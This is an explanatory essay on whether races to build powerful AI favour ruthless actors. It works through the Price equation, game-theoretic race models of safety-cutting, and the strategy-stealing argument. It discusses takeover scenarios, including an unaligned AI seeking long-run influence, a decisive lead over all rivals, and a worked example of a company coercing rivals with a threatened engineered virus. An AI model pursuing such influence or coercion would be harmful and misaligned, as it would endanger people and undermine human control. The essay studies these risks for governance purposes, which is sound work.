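# Does competition for control of powerful AI favour ruthless actors over considerate ones?

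## What it means for competition to select for ruthlessness

Companies and governments are competing to build artificial intelligence more capable than anything that exists today. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2022) treats it as beyond doubt that the great powers see leadership in AI as critical to their future wealth and power. Some ways of competing harm other people, and a competitor willing to use them has more options than one who isn't. If those extra options help, competition will tend to put powerful AI in the hands of people who care little about others. This worry is about which humans end up in charge, and it would remain even if AI systems did exactly what their owners told them.

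### The terms

An *actor* is a company, government, group or person that decides what powerful AI systems are for. A hospital board that chooses which patients a triage program should put first is an actor in a small way. The program isn't an actor, and neither is the technician who installs it on the board's orders.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Software that did the work of most people in an ordinary town, including bookkeepers, bus drivers and family doctors, for less than their wages would probably qualify. The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), who used the agricultural or industrial revolution as the benchmark in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy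 Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. This vagueness is a limited problem for the question of who wins, because the argument requires only a prize big enough to change who can give orders to whom.

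*Ruthlessness* is willingness to use means that harm others whenever doing so helps one win. A landlord is ruthless if he cuts off the heating in January to drive out a tenant because someone else will pay more. He needn't enjoy the harm, and he may be a good neighbour when harming people gains him nothing, so ruthlessness is hard to spot in advance.

*Concern for welfare* means giving weight to how others fare for its own sake, whether they are people, animals or possibly AI systems. A shopkeeper has it if she recalls a batch of faulty heaters that nobody could trace to her. If she recalls them after the newspapers find out, she may still have it, but the recall isn't evidence that she does. A *considerate actor* has concern for welfare and accepts some competitive disadvantage for it, such as losing the price of the heaters.

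Ruthlessness and concern for welfare are not exact opposites. Someone who cares about nobody may still keep her promises because her religion demands it, in which case she isn't ruthless. A revolutionary may care about millions of people and therefore do anything to win. An AI company founder who believes humanity would be safe only if he won is in the same position. So a contest could favour ruthless means without favouring indifference to welfare, at least at first.

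### Three ways to end up with a ruthless winner

In a hypothetical example, a dozen tanneries share a river. Years later only one is left, and its owner pours waste into the water and doesn't care who drinks it. At least three different histories could have led to this.

Competition among twelve tanneries can leave a ruthless owner in control in three ways. In the first, a few owners dump their waste from the start, sell cheaper leather and drive the clean tanneries out of business, though no owner's character changes. This is a *selection effect*, in which winners differ from entrants because a trait changes the odds of winning. In the second, all twelve owners begin clean, but as prices fall they start dumping one after another to stay in business. This is a *pressure effect*, in which competition makes all entrants behave worse, whoever wins. In the third, the surviving owner stays decent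 while he is competing, but changes once he employs half the town and nobody dares to refuse him anything. This is an *effect of holding power*, a change in a person's conduct or values after gaining power.

People often confuse pressure with selection, partly because the two often occur together. Dafoe, who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that once one group adopts a technology for advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Groups that adopt it are responding to pressure, while the loss of resources by those that don't is selection.

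The difference matters for remedies. Under pure pressure, every tanner would welcome a rule that bound all twelve, whereas under selection the dumpers are winning and have every reason to oppose it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, between races that hurt all participants and contests that put good values at a disadvantage. A rule about the contest does nothing to counter the effect of holding power, which calls for limits on the winner after he has won.

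Each process also needs its own evidence. Showing selection requires comparing winners with losers on a trait measured before the contest. For pressure, the useful comparison is between the same actors under weak and intense competition. For the effect of holding power, it is between the same person before and after gaining power. Biographies of ruthless winners provide none of these comparisons.

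### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation that makes the first of these divisions exact. In words: the change in the average trait equals the covariance of success and trait, plus the change within actors, both divided by average success. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how ruthless an actor is at the start of a stage, w is its success in that stage, and Δz is how much its ruthlessness changes during the stage. A bar and E both denote an average over all entrants. In a knockout contest, w can be 1 for an actor that gets through and 0 for one that doesn't. Biologists sometimes count survival as success too; *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, for example, includes both an individual's own survival and its offspring in its fitness.

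After the stage, each actor counts in proportion to its success, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ plus the second term, E(wΔz)/w̄. Because Cov(w, z) is defined as E(wz) − w̄z̄, the difference E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ equals the first term, Cov(w, z)/w̄.

The covariance is positive when the more ruthless actors have above-average success. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) treats this term as the general definition of selection, in biology and elsewhere. Gardner measures success relative to the average, so his version does not divide by w̄. He also rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of success against the trait. Selection for ruthlessness therefore requires that entrants differ in ruthlessness and that these differences are correlated with success. Even in a vicious contest, the selection term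 is zero if every entrant is equally ruthless.

The second term covers everything else that happens to the actors who succeed. It includes the effects of both competitive pressure and holding power, which can be told apart only by whether the actor changed before or after it won. Once one actor holds everything and has no rivals left, there is nothing to select among, so any later change in that actor belongs to this term. Because the term weights actors by success, it leaves out harm that the losers did under pressure before they dropped out.

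Some theorists consider the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. The equation is an identity, true whatever the numbers, and it predicts nothing. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to know that goals decide the game. The equation is useful in roughly the same way for contests over AI, because it defines what would count as selection, though it does not show whether any is happening.

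### Ten entrants, three of them ruthless

Suppose three ruthless and seven considerate actors enter a contest, and each ruthless actor has a 40% chance of getting through each stage, while each considerate one has a 20% chance. On average, 1.2 ruthless actors and 1.4 considerate ones get through the first stage, so the ruthless share rises from 30% to 1.2 out of 2.6, or 46%. The equation gives the same answer. With z = 1 for ruthless actors and 0 for considerate ones, average success is 0.26 and the covariance between z and success is 0.12 − 0.078 = 0.042. Dividing the covariance by average success gives 0.16, which is the increase in the ruthless share.

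Selection compounds over successive stages, so it can greatly change the mix of actors without being severe at any one stage. The ratio of ruthless to considerate actors starts at 3:7 and doubles at each stage, to 6:7, 12:7 and 24:7. The chance that the winner is ruthless therefore rises from 30% to 46% after one stage, 63% after two and 77% after three.

For AI, one can name four stages:

- **Entering the contest.** Some people who think the technology dangerous will refuse to build it, which changes the field before anything else happens.
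- **Leading an organisation.** Candidates for the top post compete with colleagues, and boards, investors or parties choose among them.
- **Winning the race.** One company or state gets ahead of the others.
- **Keeping power.** The winner holds on against rivals, employees, courts and voters.

People compete in the first two stages, but the competitors in the third are mostly organisations. A ruthless chief executive makes a company ruthless only to the extent that he can make decisions alone.

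The factor of two is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and the result depends heavily on it. If ruthlessness doubles the chance of passing two stages but halves it in a third, perhaps because nobody will work for a known cheat, the final figure is 46% instead of 77%. The starting field matters as much. With one ruthless entrant in twenty, three doublings bring the figure to only 30%. The advantage also shrinks where most entrants pass anyway. If 60% of considerate actors pass a stage, ruthless actors can't be twice as likely to pass it.

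A high share of ruthless actors among the survivors does not by itself show that ruthlessness helped them survive. In the table, three single stages all start with 30% ruthless entrants and end with 46% ruthless survivors.

| | Ruthless entrants who pass | Considerate entrants who pass | Considerate passers who turn ruthless | Selection term | Change within actors | Ruthless share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
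| Selection alone | 40% | 20% | none | +16 points | 0 | 46% |
| Change within actors alone | 30% | 30% | 23% | 0 | +16 points | 46% |
| Change within actors, against selection | 20% | 40% | 34% | −12 points | +28 points | 46% |

In the last row, ruthlessness halves an entrant's chances, yet the survivors are still more ruthless than the entrants as a group. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, made the same point by simulating a thousand singers over twenty generations, each learning from five predecessors. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation. In the first, singers of simple songs attracted more pupils, which is selection. In the second, pupils picked their teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted the most pupils, but forgetting outweighed this preference. The three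 curves look almost identical. Nettle argues that biologists can usually ignore the second term because genes mostly copy faithfully, whereas people change what they adopt, and in consistent directions. Companies and governments are surely more like the singers than like genes in this respect.

A considerate actor may turn ruthless halfway through a stage and get through because of it. In the equation, this is change within an actor. It also shrinks the covariance, because it raises the success of those who entered as considerate. Ruthless behaviour could therefore greatly improve an actor's chances of success while those who entered as ruthless had hardly any advantage, because everyone else adopted the behaviour in time.

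A ruthless actor could also win by luck. Gardner averages over possible outcomes to remove luck, but a race for transformative AI may happen only once. Even a fair lottery among the ten entrants would have a three in ten chance of producing a ruthless winner.

### Where the worry comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry an early and influential form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future of uploads, human minds running as software, that can copy themselves at will. In one scenario, the competitive uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until society is technologically advanced but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but non-stop drudgery is the most competitive way to live, so play, love and art disappear. Bostrom calls the losers "eudaemonic agents", those who keep consciousness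 and interests of their own. They might die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth dwindles towards nothing, which he thinks would also be a disaster.

He claimed only that nobody has strong reason to assume this will or won't happen. His subject is also not quite ruthlessness, since the trait that loses in his scenarios is caring about anything that gives no competitive advantage, and concern for others is one example. In his account, competition can change how agents behave as well as determine which survive. Some eudaemonic agents might survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations, and some societies might scale back what they value because they foresaw that a rival would otherwise overrun them. He also notes that competing agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and that some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way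 onto the winning side.

Dafoe brought the idea into the study of AI policy under the name *value erosion*. Formal race models had dealt with the trade-off between safety and speed. In the essay *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) generalised this to anything people value that reduces competitive performance, arguing that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. His present-day examples, such as privacy and relative equality, are modest. The 2022 handbook chapter adds Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. These examples all concern pressure on decision-makers. Dafoe adds that, in the long run, competition could also act by selection, spreading whatever kinds of company, country or AI system do best in it and locking in their values.

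In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe considers the objection that centuries of military and economic competition have left people freer and better off. He replies that earlier upheavals, such as the adoption of agriculture, did not obviously improve people's lives. He suggests that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and states needed educated, willing citizens. AI could end both conditions. This explanation is a conjecture, but because it could be true, the gains of the past two centuries don't show that competition over AI would also benefit people.

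### The order of the checks

Someone judging a particular contest can take the questions in this order:

1. Does the race reward harming or endangering others, and how steeply?
2. Can a considerate actor copy a ruthless rival's way of gaining influence and keep its own goals for later? If it can't copy everything, how much competitive strength does its concern cost?
3. Can customers, allies, courts or voters punish ruthlessness hard enough to cancel the advantage?
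4. Which people have in fact gained power in organisations and in politics, and what did power do to them?
5. Have ruthless states outlasted and outgrown the others?
6. How do AI models behave when they compete, given that actors may leave more and more decisions to them?
7. What has the race between AI companies rewarded up to now?
8. If one actor gains a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to overrule all rivals together, what will its values mean for everyone else?
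9. If nobody does and the competition goes on, can concern for welfare survive it?

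## How a race to build AI first rewards cutting safety

Testing an AI system takes time, so a team that skips the tests may finish before one that runs them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) infers that those prepared to drop safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The race would then select for ruthless developers. In many formal models of AI races, however, all the competitors cut safety together and none of them gains an advantage by it. Models give the ruthless an edge only under extra assumptions, which may or may not hold in a real race.

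### Identical teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set up a simple race to which later papers keep returning. Its rules are these:

- There are n teams. Each draws a capability c at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI and wins.
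- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

Here e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster. The number µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is 0.1, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one if it takes no precautions and its rival takes every precaution. When µ is 10, a team that takes no precautions can beat a more skilled, fully careful rival only if their skill is nearly equal.

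Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, since people know their budgets but not how hard AI is to build. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If all teams choose s and one of them trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning safely is worth 1 to it and losing to a safe rival 1 − e, so each extra win is worth es on average, and the gain is εes/µ. The cost is extra risk in the races that it would have won anyway. Those are 1/n of the total, so the cost is ε/n. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost, which gives

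s = µ/(en)

or full safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so disaster follows in 50% and 80% of races.

Each of the two teams still wins half the time, as it would if both were fully careful, so they have given up half their safety for no gain. This loss comes only from the pressure of competition, since both teams have the same enmity.

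### How information changes the risk

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability. A weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose otherwise, while a strong team will probably win and doesn't want a disaster to spoil its win. The score x − s still rises with capability, so the most capable team always wins. That team also takes at least as many precautions as any other, which is nearly the opposite of the common fear that races favour the reckless. Its precautions may still be poor, since a team with a capability of 0.8 in the two-team example has a safety level of only 0.4.

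If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team again wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. A leader with a large lead can be fully safe, but one with a lead of 0.1 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) has a safety level of 0.1.

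The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No information | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they can better judge when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows none of this has to consider every rival it might be facing, and a small cut in safety usually wouldn't change the result. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

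This result depends on each team making a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and "pacing", in which a leader that has run ahead of safety research may stop and wait. The firms race when disaster is unlikely, but when it is likely enough, pacing is the only one of the two that is an equilibrium. Hiding new capabilities for a while makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. So openness about capabilities can reduce the danger when rivals can react to each other, even though it can increase the danger when each team chooses only once. A race that lasts years, with products released along the way, is closer to the case where rivals can react.

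### When the teams differ: an added calculation

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. The calculation below, which is not theirs, keeps their other rules but gives team A an enmity of 1 and team B an enmity of 0.5. Neither team knows any capabilities, and µ = 1.

Write P_i for a team's chance of winning, s_i for its safety and s_j for its rival's. If the team trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises at some rate f, and each extra win is worth s_i − (1 − e_i)s_j to it. The cost is more risk in the share P_i of races that it was going to win anyway. Neither team wants to change its choice when, for both of them,

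P_i = f(s_i − (1 − e_i)s_j)

Let d be the difference in safety, s_B − s_A. For capabilities between 0 and 1, f is 1 − d and B's chance of winning is (1 − d)²/2. Combining both teams' conditions gives 3.5d² − 5d + 0.5 = 0, so d is about 0.108. A's safety is about 0.68 and B's is about 0.78. A wins about 60% of races, and about 28% of all races end in disaster.

The table adds some other cases, all without information.

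| Enmity of A and its rival | µ | A's safety | Rival's safety | A wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 60% | 28% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 56% | 5% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 67% | 12% |

Pressure and selection now both appear. Two teams like B would be fully safe at µ = 1, but pressure from A makes B cut its safety by about a fifth. Selection shows in A's 60% chance of winning. Those odds of three to two are somewhat lower than the two to one assumed earlier for the ten entrants, and A's advantage disappears once µ reaches 2.

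Once µ falls below about 1.28, making skill matter even less doesn't help A. It still wins 60% of the time, because B cuts its safety in step. The chance of disaster keeps rising, however, and is 64% when µ is 0.5. A race can therefore be very dangerous while giving the more ruthless team only a modest advantage.

The last row of the table shows a drawback to kindness. As B's enmity falls from 1 to 0, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, but A wins more often. This is a good trade for B if it truly doesn't mind who wins, but B has been too generous if it is wrong about what A would do with the technology.

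If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the more capable one wins regardless of either team's enmity, so A and B each win half the time. But the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity. At µ = 1, 67% of B's wins end in disaster, compared with 42% of A's, because B has the more ruthless rival. A therefore wins 64% of the races that end without a disaster, even though its ruthlessness doesn't make it more likely to finish first.

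### What enmity leaves out

Enmity only partly reflects ruthlessness. It measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds disaster, and good people can mind losing very much. A physicist who had fled Nazi Germany might have had an enmity close to 1 out of concern for everyone the Nazis would enslave if they got the bomb first. A selfish investor with shares in every AI company might have an enmity near 0.

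Concern for welfare can also lower enmity. Someone who cares about the deaths of strangers will usually consider a disaster far worse than a rival's success, unless the rival seems monstrous. So the link between ruthlessness and enmity depends a lot on what competitors believe about one another, and propaganda that makes rivals look worse can lead considerate people to race recklessly.

The Armstrong model also includes only one kind of bad behaviour, which is cutting safety. A real competitor can steal a rival's designs, lie to regulators or threaten people who leave. Some of these methods harm others without endangering the person who uses them, whereas a disaster in the model always harms the winner too. Ruthlessness may therefore be a bigger advantage in practice than the 60% suggests, or a smaller one if others find out and react.

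### When unsafe developers win

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread. A safe developer needs a certain number of rounds to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. An unsafe one works v times as fast and spends nothing on precautions, but it runs a risk p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained.

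When the final prize is close and large, developers who are all unsafe split it v times as quickly as developers who are all safe, but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/v. But an individual unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one. Against an equal mix of safe and unsafe opponents, it wins three times as much of the prize as a safe developer would, so safety spreads only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3v).

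With v = 1.5, those limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, unsafe developers ruin themselves so often that others stop copying them. Between 33% and 78%, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe development takes over even though all developers would be better off if everyone developed safely. The zone widens with more developers in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the careful ones.

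When the risk is below 33%, the gain from speed outweighs the setbacks, and Han and colleagues find that enforcing safety would reduce the average payoff. Regulation can also backfire when supremacy is very far away. Developers then earn most of their income from the individual rounds, and an unsafe developer that gets caught loses that income. With the paper's own numbers and a 50% chance of getting caught in each round, safe developers do better than unsafe ones at any level of risk. But when the risk is below about 33%, they would all earn more if nobody took precautions, and in that situation Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

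That recommendation deserves some suspicion because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues checked what happens when a setback also hurts rival developers, and their conclusions for the short race still hold. But people who build no AI have no payoff in the model, so it can't show that cutting corners is good for them.

The model also treats every developer the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) repeated the race on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, and unsafe behaviour became much less common. When they gave every developer the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed from the original model.

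### The most reckless player can set everyone's pace

A considerate team in the Armstrong model has some reason to stay careful, because its precautions protect its own victory. Polborn (2025) removes that reason in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where each player decides how few restrictions to put on its technology. If any player crosses some unknown level, the technology destroys everyone. If nobody does, fewer restrictions mean a stronger technology and a better chance of winning.

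Because the least careful player determines the risk, a player who is more careful than the rest makes nobody safer and only reduces its own chance of winning. So in equilibrium all players loosen their restrictions to the same level, even if some would accept almost no risk and others would gamble with everybody's life. Whether that level is stable depends only on the most reckless player.

All the players therefore have the same chance of winning, even though they differ in ruthlessness from the start, so there is again no selection for ruthlessness. Polborn's model is the better guide if any company's system could cause a disaster, in which case a considerate company gains little by being careful alone. The Armstrong model is better if only the first powerful system could cause one.

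Polborn also finds that two is the worst number of players. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what the most reckless player would lose in a catastrophe, and the strongest technology is very likely to win. In Polborn's main example, the chance of catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium is then 42% with two players and 32% with five. With more players, one player's extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but its own death would be just as bad for it.

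Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Past a certain market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. The two models, both of which Polborn worked on, disagree because their assumptions differ. In the 2025 model, restrictions reduce only competitive strength, while in the 2026 model, safety uses up resources that could have gone to speed.

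### Falling behind

A competitor may behave more recklessly than its rival simply because it is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. In an intermediate case, which the paper calls Subversion, the leading state pauses while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Caution is a disadvantage in that case, but the two states may have exactly the same values and would swap behaviour if they swapped positions.

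*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether fear of catastrophe will lead players to wait. It argues that a catastrophe that harms every player equally cancels out of each player's choice between waiting and deploying, so its size makes no difference. That is plausible if a player expects to face the same danger whoever goes first. It doesn't hold where pausing lowers the danger, as it does in the work of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh.

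Experiments with people are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people acted as companies in a two-player race. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. The experiment tested maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

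Winners chose the unsafe option more often than losers did. This follows from the rules, because both players have the same number of rounds and only unsafe choices give extra steps, so it isn't in itself evidence of selection for ruthless players. Participants took a standard test of their appetite for risk before the race, and their answers didn't predict how they played. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and generally when they were behind.

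That looks more like pressure than selection, though the evidence is limited. Both preregistered hypotheses failed, and the findings about rivals and position come from later exploration of the data. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, so there may be some lasting difference between people. Taking risks in this game isn't evidence of ruthlessness, because an unsafe choice endangered only the player's own winnings.

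### Ways to lower the reward for risk

Less enmity makes disaster less likely in the Armstrong model, whatever the teams know about one another. When µ = 1 and two teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little time, which amounts to raising µ.

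Mergers help in most of these models. Going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% in the Armstrong model without information, at µ = 1 and e = 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Polborn's result suggests that mergers do harm unless they leave only one developer. Armstrong and colleagues also find that a larger field can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the best team in a larger field is less likely to be weak enough to gamble.

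Sharing the gains works by making it less bad to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If the pledge is half the prize and both teams value a donated dollar at 60 cents, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. At µ = 1 and without information, safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

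The pledge is less reassuring when one of the teams is ruthless. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, it doesn't change the enmity of a team that sees no value in the donations. If team A is like that and team B values the donations as much as its own gains, only B's enmity falls. A's share of victories then rises from 60% to 67%, although disaster also becomes rarer. The pledge is also hard to trust because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

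A speed limit that binds every developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe far more than one developer's restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three identical labs in the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. In the model, racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three labs lengthens it to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. If only one lab slows to that pace, the others also slow down, but by less.

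These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then adjusted the labs' sensitivity to the contest until they raced that fast, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

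Safety commitments can also be voluntary to make but binding once made. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled developers who could choose whether to promise to act safely and were punished only if they broke that promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares this with punishing all unsafe development. Both methods reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but punishing all of it also suppresses useful risk-taking where the danger is low.

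### Checking a real race

Whether a race rewards ruthlessness depends mainly on two things. The first is how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions, compared with the gap between it and its nearest rival. If testing takes six months, skipping it decides who wins when a company is six weeks ahead, but not when it is two years ahead. The second is how much more one competitor minds losing than the others do. When that difference is large and competitors can't tell how capable the others are, the more desperate one has an advantage.

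The race is likely to be milder if being first is worth less than people think. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an early start can cause premature release, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer who can copy the pioneer cheaply and avoid its accidents has little reason to take the same risks. Armstrong, Polborn and Han all treat precautions as a competitive disadvantage, which doesn't quite fit a company whose customers would leave after one serious failure, because those customers pay for precautions.

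A company may cut its safety testing because of its circumstances rather than because its leaders are ruthless. If its rivals cut theirs at the same time, the likely cause is competitive pressure, and replacing its chief executive with a kinder one might change very little. If only the company in third place cuts testing, the cause may be that it is behind. It is more useful to compare competitors in similar positions, some of which cut testing and some of which don't, and see which got ahead. Even then, a careful testing programme shows only that a company doesn't want its own AI to fail, and a ruthless owner has good reason to want that too.

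## Whether a considerate actor can copy a ruthless one

A considerate actor doesn't have to fall behind if it can compete in the same ways as a ruthless rival and then put what it gains to better use. If the rival grows rich by renting out AI accountants, a company that wants to cure malaria can rent them out too. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) developed this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where "stealing" means copying.

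Christiano imagines a world in which people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls the other 1%. He assumes that for any plan the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally well-equipped group of people could use a matching plan to gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. If these assumptions hold, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. The same reasoning applies if the 1% belongs to a ruthless company whose AI does exactly what it is told.

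### The symmetry argument

Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games the players' shares always add up to 1. Taylor also requires symmetry, so that a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. For the 99% case, the argument goes like this:

1. Divide the people into 99 groups, each as large as the rival.
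2. Let every group independently follow the rival's plan.
3. By symmetry, each group can expect as large a share as the rival.
4. The hundred equal shares add up to 1, so the rival gets 1% and the people get 99%.

If considerate actors made up 75% of the players, they could form three groups and expect a 75% share. But this is guaranteed only if they make up at least half the players. Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number and only those who picked the most popular one share the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority that secretly agrees on a random one can expect almost the whole prize. So considerate actors can't rely on copying if they are outnumbered.

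The argument depends on a fixed total because the people's share is whatever remains after subtracting the rival's. If a rival can shrink the total, an equal chance at what remains may be worth very little. The people must also know enough about the rival's plan to copy it. Taylor points out that real plans depend on a player's circumstances. A company without a search engine, for example, can't gather data the way Google does.

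Copying may also come too late. If a rival wins by disabling everyone else's data centres, learning afterwards how it did so doesn't help. The assumption requires only that an equally good plan was available from the start, but a considerate actor might have refused to carry it out.

Even perfect copying protects only the actors' shares. If one company gains an advantage by secretly recording its customers and ninety-nine others copy it, the advantage disappears, but all hundred companies are now recording their customers. Copying has removed the selection effect while leaving a large pressure effect.

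### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which directly concern ruthlessness. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a working approximation.

The most serious obstacle to copying a ruthless actor is a threat to destroy things that others value. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy this strategy. He has no firm view on how bad the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal.

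Concern for others makes an actor easier to threaten, as an example with invented numbers shows. A ruthless company with 10% of the world's resources demands half of the total and threatens to release an engineered virus if it doesn't get it. Its rival, which holds the other 90%, would keep 50% by giving in. If it refuses, it keeps all 90% if the threat is a bluff and loses everything if the company attacks. A rival that cares only about its own share should refuse if it puts the chance of an attack below 44%. A rival that also counts the deaths, as a loss equal to another 90% of the world's resources, should refuse only if it puts the chance below 22%.

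The threat still has to be believable, and most ruthless people want to live. It is most believable from someone with an enmity close to 1, for whom losing would be about as bad as carrying out the threat. The rival can also protect itself with a firm policy of never giving in, if others believe it will stick to that policy.

Recklessness is a milder version of the same problem, since an actor that cares less about disaster can use productive but dangerous methods. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to succeed than someone merely careless. But that reasoning is about how the world might end and doesn't settle who wins. In the race models, the more bitter of two teams won up to about two thirds of the time by taking more risks.

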